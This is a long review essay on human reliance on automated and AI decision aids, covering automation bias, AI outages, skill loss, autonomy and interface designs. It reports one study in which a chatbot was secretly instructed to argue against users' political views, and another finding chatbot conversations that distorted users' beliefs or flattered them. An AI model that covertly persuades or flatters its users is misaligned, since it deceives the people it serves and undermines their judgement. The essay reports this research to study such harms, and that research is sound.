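If people lose track of a task as a machine takes over more of it, the most helpful systems should also leave them least prepared for a failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea. They rely largely on a 2014 meta-analysis, written by several of them, of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

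The experiments measured performance in very different ways, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and from worst to best performance, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 that it always went with worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work, but −0.34 in the nine experiments that tested what happened when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand. More automation also tended to reduce people's workload and their awareness of what was going on, though less consistently.

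The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action. The averages in these experiments were 0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that people who still have to choose an action keep track of the situation, which prepares them to take over. If they are right, a chatbot that recommends which job to take leaves its user less prepared than one that only compares the jobs. But the figure of −0.90 appears to rest on only two experiments, both from the same research group in Berlin. Rankings also show only that performance got worse, not by how much.

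*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes one of the two. Fifty-six engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft life-support system and repaired its faults. Some worked by hand. Others had an aid that diagnosed each fault, an aid that also listed the steps for fixing it, or an aid that carried out those steps once the student agreed. All three aids improved performance until they broke down. After that, only students with the most automated aid had trouble returning to manual work. In this experiment, then, the trouble appeared only when the aid carried out the repair, one stage later than the meta-analysis suggests.

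When the errors were silent, however, the students were about equally prone to automation bias with all three aids. Limiting a system to analysis may therefore prepare people for an outage without helping them much to catch wrong outputs.

Manzey and colleagues cite a study of pilots that suggests the opposite. Some pilots had an aid that identified where ice was forming on the aircraft, and others had one that also recommended what to do. When the aid was wrong, both groups did worse than pilots without an aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that something didn't fit. Performance dropped more among those who got recommendations.

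In two earlier experiments with the life-support simulator, 21% of participants in one and 75% in the other followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid. Most of them had not looked at the readings that would have exposed the error, and few of those who had checked everything made the mistake. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. In the 2012 work, Manzey and colleagues found that some people looked at the contradictory readings but failed to take them in. Catching a silent error therefore depends on attention as well as knowledge, so someone who could easily diagnose the fault without the aid may still miss it.

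#### The dispute over trained operators

Students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, so it provides little evidence about professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether such data could guide the design of complex workplaces. They then looked for the effect among licensed nuclear power crews, who worked through realistic procedures in a full plant simulator, and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They found that more automation neither reduced the crews' workload nor made them worse at dealing with a failure, and that the crews' awareness of the situation improved.

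Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this experiment never failed. The software that guided the crews through procedures worked throughout, and the failure was in a valve in the simulated plant. Good software ought to help people deal with a broken valve, so the result does not show what they would do if the software itself broke down or gave them a wrong step.

They also object to the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it could have missed a real effect. The researchers did ask the operators directly, and as automation increased, the operators reported more of the problems that the lumberjack effect predicts.

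The point about the valve is convincing, so the experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. But Jamieson and Skraaning are right that students in a short simulation are a poor guide to a trained crew, who have colleagues, alarms and detailed knowledge of the plant. A crew may also have spent years getting used to the automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is still open for real workplaces.

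Air France 447 shows why the dispute is hard to settle. When the probes failed, the autopilot disconnected, as its designers intended. By the standard that Wickens and colleagues apply to the nuclear experiment, the automation may not have failed, but the pilots still lost its help.

### When AI tools stop working

People now lose access to AI tools fairly often. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* summarises Ookla's analysis of problems that American users reported on the website Downdetector. Ookla, a company that tracks the performance of internet services, counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot together had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude.

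These figures count complaints, not how long outages lasted. A service that is gaining users quickly will also exceed ten times its usual number of complaints more easily. ChatGPT, which already had a very large number of users, improved on another measure, as its typical number of daily complaints fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later.

#### Measured effects

A laboratory experiment in 2026 tested what happens when people expect to use AI and then can't. The researchers gave 71 American university students timed verbal, mathematical and writing tasks. One group had no AI and another had ChatGPT throughout. The researchers promised ChatGPT to a third group and then staged an IT fault. These students wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected help.

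Afterwards, the researchers offered the students a chance to improve their answers with a supposedly advanced AI model that gave wrong answers. Students who had lost access to ChatGPT were more likely to replace their own answers with the wrong ones. The failure did not seem to make them more suspicious of AI, perhaps because they doubted their own work more, or saw the fault as bad luck unrelated to whether an AI's answers are right.

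The results are preliminary, and with about 24 students in each group they need repeating. Nobody loses a skill in a single session, so the students must have done worse for some other reason, such as annoyance or having planned their work around a tool they never got. A short outage may therefore reduce performance even among people whose skills are intact, and this drop is easy to confuse with loss of skill. If the result about wrong answers holds up, people may also be less careful just after an outage.

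More reassuringly, customer-support agents worked no more slowly during AI outages than before they had the AI, though they already knew the job.

#### What people report

Other evidence comes from people's own accounts. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, recruited ten heavy users of language models in South Korea and asked them to work without the models for four days, writing in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. Six were students, and the others were a junior developer, an English teacher, a content creator and a DJ.

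The participants often misjudged how long tasks would take, and some had to rearrange their schedules or work overtime. Some put work off until the four days were over. Others accepted lower standards, like the graduate student who stopped polishing her English emails to her professor. The developer called himself someone "who can't even catch a bug". Another participant said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never written code without ChatGPT.

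They also described benefits. Several understood their work better and felt it was more their own. Many had got out of the habit of asking colleagues for help because they feared being a nuisance, but two who did ask found people more helpful than the AI.

These accounts can show where an outage might cause problems, but not how serious they would be, because nobody measured the quality or speed of the work. The participants also knew when their tools would come back, so they could postpone tasks that people in a real outage might have to do at once, and everyone around them still had AI. Oh and colleagues think the difficulties arose because people had organised their work around instant help. Losing that help would cause trouble whether or not anyone had become less able, so they do not regard the difficulties as proof of lost skill.

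Public reactions to real outages are even weaker evidence, because people who got on with their work had little reason to post online. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) examines what people wrote on Reddit when ChatGPT went down in December 2024, and finds frustration, jokes, anxiety and tips for coping.

### Outages and silent errors in numbers

An invented example shows how the harms of dependence might compare. An office decides 10,000 cases a year with the help of a system that is down 2% of the time and, when running, is wrong in 5% of cases. At first, the staff decide 85% of cases correctly without the system and catch 60% of its errors. After some years of relying on it, they decide only 75% correctly without it and catch only 30% of its errors. For simplicity, they accept every correct output and fix every error they catch.

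| | Before | After years of dependence | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases decided during outages | 200 | 200 | |
| Mistakes in those cases | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong outputs while the system is running | 490 | 490 | |
| Wrong outputs that staff miss | 196 | 343 | 147 |
| All mistakes | 226 | 393 | 167 |

The loss of unaided accuracy lowers overall accuracy by 0.02 × (0.85 − 0.75) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. Missing more of the system's errors lowers it by 0.98 × 0.05 × (0.60 − 0.30) = 0.0147, or about 1.5 points. The two losses would be equal if the system were down about 13% of the time.

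The office is still much better off with the system. Even after years of dependence, its staff get 96.1% of cases right, compared with 85% if they had kept all their skills and never used it. A manager who looked only at this comparison would see no reason to worry. Switching the system off now and then would reveal the drop in the staff's unaided accuracy from 85% to 75%, but not the larger loss, which arises only while the system is on. To find that loss, someone would have to check a sample of the system's outputs independently and see which errors the staff had let through.

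The result depends mainly on how much staff's ability to catch errors declines. If the share they catch fell only from 60% to 56%, silent errors would do no more harm than outages. No study has measured this decline over years of real work. The drop in unaided accuracy is also uncertain, since two of the three colonoscopy studies found no drop among experienced doctors.

### Why the average understates an outage

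A system that is down two per cent of the time could be down for half an hour every day or for one whole week a year. The week is likely to be much worse, because work piles up. Suppose that ten caseworkers each handle six cases an hour with the system and three without it, and that 50 new cases arrive every hour. If the system goes down for everyone for four hours, 200 cases arrive and the office handles 120, leaving 80 waiting. Once the system is back, the office can handle 60 cases an hour, only ten more than arrive, so it needs another eight hours to catch up.

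If caseworkers each lost the system for four hours at different times instead of all at once, the total time without it would be the same, but their colleagues would make up for each loss. The office could still handle 57 cases an hour, and nobody would have to wait.

An outage that affects everyone also removes the usual sources of help. A caseworker whose computer has crashed can ask a colleague to run the file, but when the system is down for the whole office, the colleague can't run it either and may have lost the same skills. When the accounting firm took its software away from all its accountants, even the experienced ones had to relearn the work.

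Switching to another product may not help either, because competing AI tools can depend on the same infrastructure. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services around the world. A month earlier, a fault in Amazon's cloud service led to more than 315,000 problem reports in the United States. ICT Business cites it as an example of how cloud failures can spread to AI tools. An office with a second chatbot as a backup would need to check whether both run on the same cloud.

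Outages also tend to come at bad times. Disruptions to Claude clustered partly around surges in demand. In the Air France case, the weather that blocked the probes also brought turbulence, which made the aircraft harder to fly by hand. If the conditions that cause a failure also make the task harder, people will do worse than a test on an ordinary day suggests. The office's staff might get 75% of cases right in a planned exercise and far fewer in a real emergency.

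Finally, an average gives every mistake equal weight. In the invented office, dependence causes 20 extra mistakes a year during outages and 147 through silent errors. If an outage comes during a flood, when families need emergency payments the same day, a wrong refusal could do much more harm than in a normal week, when the family has time to appeal. If a mistake during an outage does more than about seven times as much harm as a silent error, dependence does more harm through outages than through silent errors.

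## Does depending on a system always reduce a person's autonomy?

Depending on a system can increase a person's autonomy as well as reduce it, if autonomy means the ability to pursue one's goals, as it does in value sensitive design. After years of dependence, the staff of the invented benefits office made more mistakes than before, but they still decided far more cases correctly than they had without the system. If their goal was to get claims right, the system had made them better able to do so. The effect on autonomy depends largely on whether people can tell how well the system serves them and whether they can stop using it without serious loss. The effect is less clear when a system also changes what people want.

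### How dependence can help

People often give up control over small things to gain it over larger ones. A standard software interface gives users less freedom to arrange things as they like, but as Friedman points out, they don't have to learn a new one whenever they change machines. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of chatbot conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of a navigator who has GPS but can no longer steer by the stars. They do not count this as disempowerment, because in their view losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed the skill to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on it.

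Delegation can also protect judgement. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgement as a resource that runs out when people are tired or overloaded. They imagine a military commander who can handle the present threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened a second front. Letting an automated system intercept incoming missiles frees her attention for decisions that need it more. If she insisted on deciding everything herself, she would control more decisions but make many of them badly. Wood and Rebera add that she should not use a system unless she has at least a rough idea of how it works and what mistakes it might make.

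Some philosophers hold relational accounts of autonomy, on which people's ties to others are part of what makes them autonomous. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, note that people are born with only the potential to govern themselves and develop it through the support and respect of others. People also rely on languages, tools and institutions that others created. Relying on colleagues, textbooks and a thermometer does not make a nurse less autonomous, and it is not obvious why relying on a sepsis alert would.

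*Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) reports a more practical argument, which the surgeon Nabil Chehade made at a discussion among American health leaders in November 2026. When younger surgeons were training in keyhole and robotic surgery, Chehade worried that they would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. But over the next 15 to 20 years, he said, the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

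This recollection is a good reply to anyone who wants to preserve every skill, but it comes from one surgeon. A patient with a complication that still needs open surgery is in danger if nobody on duty can perform it. Surgeons also could not have known in advance that the technology would catch up. A surgeon using a robot is still operating and can see what the instruments are doing, whereas a doctor who accepts a diagnosis from an AI may have no opinion of their own. At the same event, Eric Poon of Duke Health said "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and asked which skills clinicians need to keep.

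### The calculator comparison

People who defend dependence often mention the calculator, which has made most of us worse at mental arithmetic, though this rarely matters. Buijsman and colleagues accept the example but say that calculators are far more reliable than AI and that their serious failures are easier to spot. Nobody therefore has to practise working without a calculator, even for high-risk tasks.

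The second difference is in what users know. Someone multiplying 19 by 21 on a calculator might press an extra key and get 3,990. They will probably notice the mistake, because 20 times 20 is 400. They may have forgotten long multiplication, but they learned arithmetic before they relied on the calculator and still have a feel for numbers. A caseworker who sees a risk score of 73 has no comparable way to tell that it should have been 37.

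People can safely lose a skill if they keep enough of it to recognise a bad result, as calculators show. Buijsman and colleagues similarly argue that even if AI writes most code, people will still need to learn to program, because that is how they come to understand software well enough to find what is wrong with it.

A person who cannot judge a system's output cannot tell whether it serves their goals. Friedman noticed this in early software agents that sorted mail or news. Some explained a recommendation by pointing to a similar past case, but the user still couldn't readily check whether the agent was following the user's own principles. Such an agent might serve its user very well, but the user would have to trust that it did.

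People can rely on experts and systems they can't assess themselves, provided that someone competent and independent has done so. Airline passengers can't judge a pilot's flying, and most patients can't check a prescription, but licensing bodies examine pilots and doctors, investigators look into accidents, and patients can ask for a second opinion. A hospital that tests a sepsis model on its own patients makes this assessment for its nurses, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to take a job usually has nobody to assess its advice for them.

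### When delegation leaves a person in charge

These arguments suggest four conditions under which people can hand over a task and still govern themselves:

1. They know that they have handed it over.
2. They endorse the arrangement.
3. They can judge how well it serves them, either directly or through someone they have good reason to trust.
4. They can withdraw from it at a bearable cost.

In practice, the first condition matters even when the system does exactly what the person would have done. *Threats to Autonomy from Emerging ICTs* (Dainow, 2017) describes a disagreement among philosophers about such cases. Some hold that a decision made for someone preserves their autonomy if they would have agreed with it. Others hold that any decision denied to a person restricts it. The first view is attractive for trivial matters, such as a filter that deletes only junk mail, but people can find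 out whether they would have agreed only if they know that there was a decision.

Endorsing a system has to mean more than being content with it. In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe the philosopher John Christman's view that people's values are their own if they would not feel alienated from them after sustained reflection, including on how they came to hold them. They give the example of an employee whose boss keeps promoting others, and who comes to think that the better jobs were not attractive anyway. A caseworker who has never been allowed to work without a risk score might likewise come to prefer having one. That preference is weak evidence of what the caseworker would choose if there were a real alternative.

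The condition about withdrawal is the most disputed. Marina Oshana, another philosopher whom Rubel and colleagues discuss, imagines a woman who, after thinking about it, chooses to be subservient in her marriage. She finds the life gratifying, but she has no say in important family decisions and has not developed the skills and contacts to change her situation. Oshana concludes that she lacks autonomy, because autonomy requires the power to run one's own life, whether or not one wants to use it. By this standard, a contented user who can no longer work without a chatbot has a problem even if the chatbot is excellent, because its provider can change it, raise its price or withdraw it.

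Oshana says the same of a monk who freely submits to a strict religious order, and many people would disagree. The condition is also too strict for some technologies. Someone with a pacemaker can't give it up without serious harm, but they are no less self-governing for depending on it. Being able to withdraw matters most when the person could otherwise make the decision themselves, or when others can use the dependence to control them.

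The table applies the conditions to a hypothetical programmer who has an assistant write most of her code, and to a doctor who disagrees with NarxCare, the opioid-risk system.

| Condition | Programmer with a coding assistant | Doctor who disagrees with NarxCare |
|---|---|---|
| Knows of the delegation | Yes, she asks for the code | Yes |
| Endorses it | Yes, it gives her more time to design the software | No, the doctor follows scores that seem wrong |
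| Can judge how well it serves them | Yes, she can test the code and repair it | Often, from knowing the patient |
| Can withdraw | Yes, but she would work more slowly | Only by risking the loss of a medical licence |

The programmer meets all four conditions, at least for now. If she stops reading the code, she may gradually lose the ability to judge it. The engineers who learned a new library with AI did worst on questions about finding errors, so this is a real risk.

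The doctor's case fails for a different reason. NarxCare screens a person's whole history of medication purchases, which can include painkillers for a pet. A doctor may learn that the pills were for the patient's dog, an important fact that the score leaves out. But according to Buijsman and colleagues, a doctor who acts on such knowledge risks prosecution and losing their licence.

### Can advice change what people want?

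All four conditions assume that people have their own goals, which they use to judge a system. Buijsman and colleagues argue that losing those goals is worse than losing a skill. People can recover a skill, sometimes just by working without the system, but people whose values have shifted will judge the shift by their new values and may see nothing wrong with it. This argument is strong if such shifts happen, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

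People's opinions can shift easily when they write with a biased assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote about social media, some of them with such an assistant. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without help.

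In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote posts about social media with a biased AI assistant leaned towards its view, and not just because accepting suggestions was faster. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on their posts leaned the assistant's way. The posts did so from the first sentence, so arguments probably did not persuade people gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they write. But the study tested opinions about social media rather than deeply held values, the researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong bias, and they asked for opinions only once, soon after the task.

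*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether an AI's influence continues once it is gone. Participants looked at grids of dark and light cells and decided whether each one showed an invented disease. The right answer depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most grids but was always wrong about those with one particular 40/60 mix. In one experiment with 197 people, those who started with the AI misjudged 37% of these grids while they had it and 33% after it was gone. Those who started alone misjudged 7% before they got the AI.

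About 81% of the participants in that experiment had noticed that the AI made mistakes, so knowing that the system was fallible did not prevent the effect. The effect was weaker in an earlier experiment, where the error rate fell from 35% to 18% when the AI was removed, although people who had never had it had an error rate of only 5%. Vicente and Matute accept that some participants may have been slow to start paying attention again. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, and the participants were students and online volunteers, not doctors. The experiments also measured errors, not values, so they are better evidence of damage to competence than to authenticity.

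The best evidence on effects over months comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others used the ordinary version, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

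Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant. The researchers estimated that this would have shifted the vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval (−1.6 to 3.7) easily includes zero. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

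Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, which exaggerates the contrast with the covert effect. But the covert effect was still only about 0.10 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours of the trial. The effect was also small partly because the covert group read little about the subject. Four in ten of them never came across it, and when it did come up, the chatbot typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

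These results count against the hypothesis of Buijsman and colleagues that small shifts accumulate. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them were no more persuaded than others. People with the altered chatbot also rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

A smaller test within the same project is less reassuring. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present it favourably to half of them. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.10. So a conversation about a subject can have a lasting effect, even though passing remarks may have little. The main result is good news about covert political influence but much weaker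 evidence about personal advice, because someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or a partner has chosen the subject and may discuss it for an hour.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. They used Claude to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them, and looked for ones that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each kind made up less than one in a thousand conversations. Severe risks to beliefs were the most common, at 0.076%, which would be 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that had 100 million a day.

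The risk was concentrated in personal advice. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and apparently sent the chatbot's messages word for word. A few later told the chatbot they regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

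The researchers found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. They found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually been distorted. But they could recognise such cases only from what users said in the conversation, such as expressions of regret, and a person whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret. The method is therefore least able to detect the harm that most worries Buijsman and colleagues.

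In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with a moderate or severe risk. They may have liked being flattered or wanted someone else to decide. Either way, a user's approval just after a conversation is poor evidence of the endorsement on reflection that Christman's account requires.

These studies show that AI can shift opinions in a single conversation, and that some of the shift can last for weeks. None shows that people who take AI advice for months end up with values they would once have rejected. An experiment that recorded people's values and then followed them as they used a chatbot for personal decisions could test this far better than one about basic income.

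### Is control worth having for its own sake?

A user might still lose something by following a system that met all four conditions and always made better decisions than they did. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that autonomy is valuable both in itself and as part of a good life. If so, a loss of control is bad even when it causes no other harm, though better results may outweigh it.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people value control for its own sake. Participants could keep a decision about a project or hand it to a partner whose interests partly differed from theirs. They stated the minimum effort the partner would have to make before they would hand it over. At that minimum, the two options should have seemed equally good to them. Each option amounted to a gamble with a set chance of a set payment, so the researchers later asked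 the same people to price each gamble with no decision attached. Most put a higher price on the gamble that went with giving up control, which means they had been willing to accept a worse gamble to keep the decision.

This is good evidence that many people value control beyond what it earns them. But the alternative was to let another person decide, and some participants may have kept control more because they disliked depending on that person than because they liked deciding. They might feel differently about a machine. In the drone experiment, people whose AI left them only one action felt less autonomous than everyone else, which suggests that people also care about losing control to a machine, though some chatbot users seem glad to be told what to do.

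How much weight a user's preference about control deserves depends on who bears the consequences. Friedman's workshop report describes animation software with few built-in restrictions, which made it fast and flexible but liable to crash. Some users accepted the crashes in return for more control, while others would have given up some control for reliability. Since the animators themselves lost the work when the software crashed, it was reasonable to let them choose.

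### When one person's autonomy affects another

A clinician's choice is different because the patient bears most of the consequences. If the hypothetical radiologist keeps the final say only because she values it, two more patients in every hundred get a wrong answer than if she always followed the system's advice. Her enjoyment of deciding doesn't justify those errors to the patients, because a doctor's discretion is supposed to help them.

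Often it does. A system's average accuracy matters less to a patient than whether it is right about them. The patient with the dog needs a doctor who is free to depart from the score. Patients also have goals that may not be in the data. One may want every possible test, while another would rather live with some uncertainty than have a biopsy. A doctor who asks about these goals and adjusts the decision uses their own autonomy to protect the patient's.

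The case for discretion is strongest when the professional has information the system lacks, such as a fact about the patient or the patient's wishes. The call screeners in Allegheny County had such information, and families benefited from it. When a professional has only the same image as the system and reads it less accurately, the patient's interest in a correct diagnosis should normally come before the professional's discretion. Even then, a patient might reasonably prefer a human decision and accept a higher risk of error, but the patient should make that choice, not the doctor.

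Safety can also justify limits on what users may do. Friedman mentions that some users have malicious intentions and that others mean well but have poor judgement. Laitinen and Sahlgren think respecting autonomy is a serious duty that only weightier duties can override, but they also think the importance of a restriction depends on what is at stake. They borrow an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, who contrasts limits on religious freedom with having to stop at a red light. The red light hardly limits a driver's autonomy and may even increase it, because drivers can plan a journey much better when they know that others will stop too.

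Prescribing software that refuses a dose ten times the safe maximum restricts a doctor in the way a red light restricts a driver. The doctor almost certainly did not intend to prescribe that much, and the limit protects the patient without affecting any decision the doctor wanted to make. The threat of punishment behind a NarxCare score is also meant to protect patients, but it interferes with a decision that depends on the individual patient.

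## Which designs keep the decision with the person?

People often lose control of a decision because of how a system presents its output, and designers can change that. A doctor who fears losing a licence over a NarxCare score, however, needs a change in the rules more than a change in the interface. The best-supported design has the person and the system judge the same case separately, though most of the evidence comes from breast screening. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the system's advice often helps them reject wrong advice, but many dislike it. Explanations are the most popular remedy but usually help little, and warnings that a case is unusual remain largely untested.

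### Why explanations often fail

Some systems show reasons for their recommendations, such as the features that raised a score or a shaded region on a scan. People are supposed to check these reasons before they decide. But Buijsman and colleagues report that popular explanation techniques have not made people better at rejecting wrong outputs and accepting right ones, or at predicting what the system would do with a new case.

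*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. If a sepsis alert listed the weights of all 66 features in its model, a nurse could examine the patient faster than she could read the list. If it instead pointed out that the patient's blood pressure had fallen twice since noon, she could check that in seconds.

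Showing people the evidence may therefore help more than giving them explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could open the two documents it had used. Some also read an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants overwhelmingly rated the documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right. Those who had an explanation used the documents less, unless the explanation seemed flawed.

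What people find useful does not always improve their decisions. Easy access probably also matters a great deal. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened links to a chatbot's sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

The benefit also depends on the task. In a visual reasoning experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), most of the gain in accuracy came from the AI's answer, and the extra information given to different groups made no significant difference. Explanations can also do harm. In one case, fluent prose led lay people to accept wrong verdicts on moles.

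### Explaining the user's likely mistake

A doctor who had medication B in mind wants to know why the system recommends A instead, but most explanations only list the points in favour of A. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explains the difference. One model recommends an option. Another, trained on choices that people made without help, predicts the mistake a typical person would make. The system compares the two options, and a language model puts the differences into words.

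The researchers tested this with the task of choosing exercise for invented people. Natalie, for example, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The screen shows that many people would choose resistance training for her and that the AI suggests pilates, with the explanation that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. An ordinary explanation would list every reason pilates suits her, including her fitness and her liking for indoor classes.

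The 628 participants did five cases alone, 14 with one kind of support or none, and five more alone. The AI was wrong in four of the 14.

| Support in the 14 cases | Correct during those cases | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | About 30% | | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the participant's own answer, given first | 57% | 59% | 43% |
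| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 56% | 58% | 47% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted mistake did better on their own afterwards than people who saw ordinary explanations, and were about as accurate while they had help. They also felt more autonomous. This is good evidence that an explanation's content can help people learn, at least for a few minutes. The comparison with no AI is less reliable, because the researchers excluded people who scored close to chance from the groups that had AI but not from the group without it.

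But the contrast did not help people reject wrong advice. Whenever the AI was wrong, it suggested the mistake that people were most likely to make, and the contrast was with an even less suitable exercise. Participants with any kind of AI support got 14% of these cases right, compared with 29% for people without AI. A contrast with a better option might have helped, but Buçinca and colleagues did not test that.

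The benefit also varied between people. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for those who scored low. How competent or autonomous people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

### Committing to an answer first

Cognitive forcing interrupts the habit of accepting advice. The system may hide its recommendation until the person has given an answer, make them wait for it, or show it only on request. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make themselves consider alternatives. Cognitive forcing changes when the person makes a judgement but leaves the advice unchanged.

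In 2021, Buçinca and others found that such designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the designs that worked best were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. An employer could impose such a design on caseworkers, but chatbot users would probably switch to another product.

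Later tests have given mixed results. *AI Watchdog* concludes that forcing works more reliably than explanations in single decisions, but it also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and none of the three forcing designs tested reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced. The designs did particularly badly among people with a low "need for cognition", those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. These are presumably the people most likely to accept advice without checking it.

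In the exercise experiment, people who committed to an answer first followed as many wrong suggestions as everyone else. Buçinca and colleagues think this was because the system then explained why the person's answer was worse than the AI's, which made its advice more persuasive. These participants also felt less competent and less autonomous than those who saw the contrast before deciding. Committing first may therefore protect people only if the system doesn't then give them reasons to abandon their answer.

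Designers could reserve friction for the people and cases that need it. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) used data from 142 people to train a system that chose what kind of help to give, such as an explanation without a recommendation or help only on request. Its choice depended on the user's need for cognition, the AI's uncertainty and other factors. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version trained to improve accuracy consistently led to better decisions than other kinds of support. The version trained to help people learn helped them learn only in the first experiment, and only if they had a low need for cognition.

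The same research found that people with a low need for cognition rarely asked for help when they had to request it. Giving help only on request may protect them from bad advice, but it may also leave them without useful advice. A system that adapts to each user also takes over the decision about how much help that person gets. Users could keep some control over that decision if they could see and change the setting.

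### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 American doctors. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its analysis with the doctor's. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary references such as medical websites, then read the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

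Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the analysis. The AI alone scored 87%. The difference of 3.0 percentage points between the two orders could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. That group also took 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the other group, though this difference may be chance.

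A hospital that cared only about average scores would have some reason to let the AI go first. But the researchers did not plant errors in the AI's analysis, so the trial can't show which order makes doctors better at rejecting them. In Xu's dermatology experiment, doctors did depend more on the AI when they saw its suggestion first. The two groups in the 2026 trial also differed in more than the order, because doctors who answered first automatically got a comparison of the two analyses, while the others could choose whether to see it.

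The researchers could also see what the advice changed when doctors answered first. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that always showed the AI's analysis first could not make this comparison.

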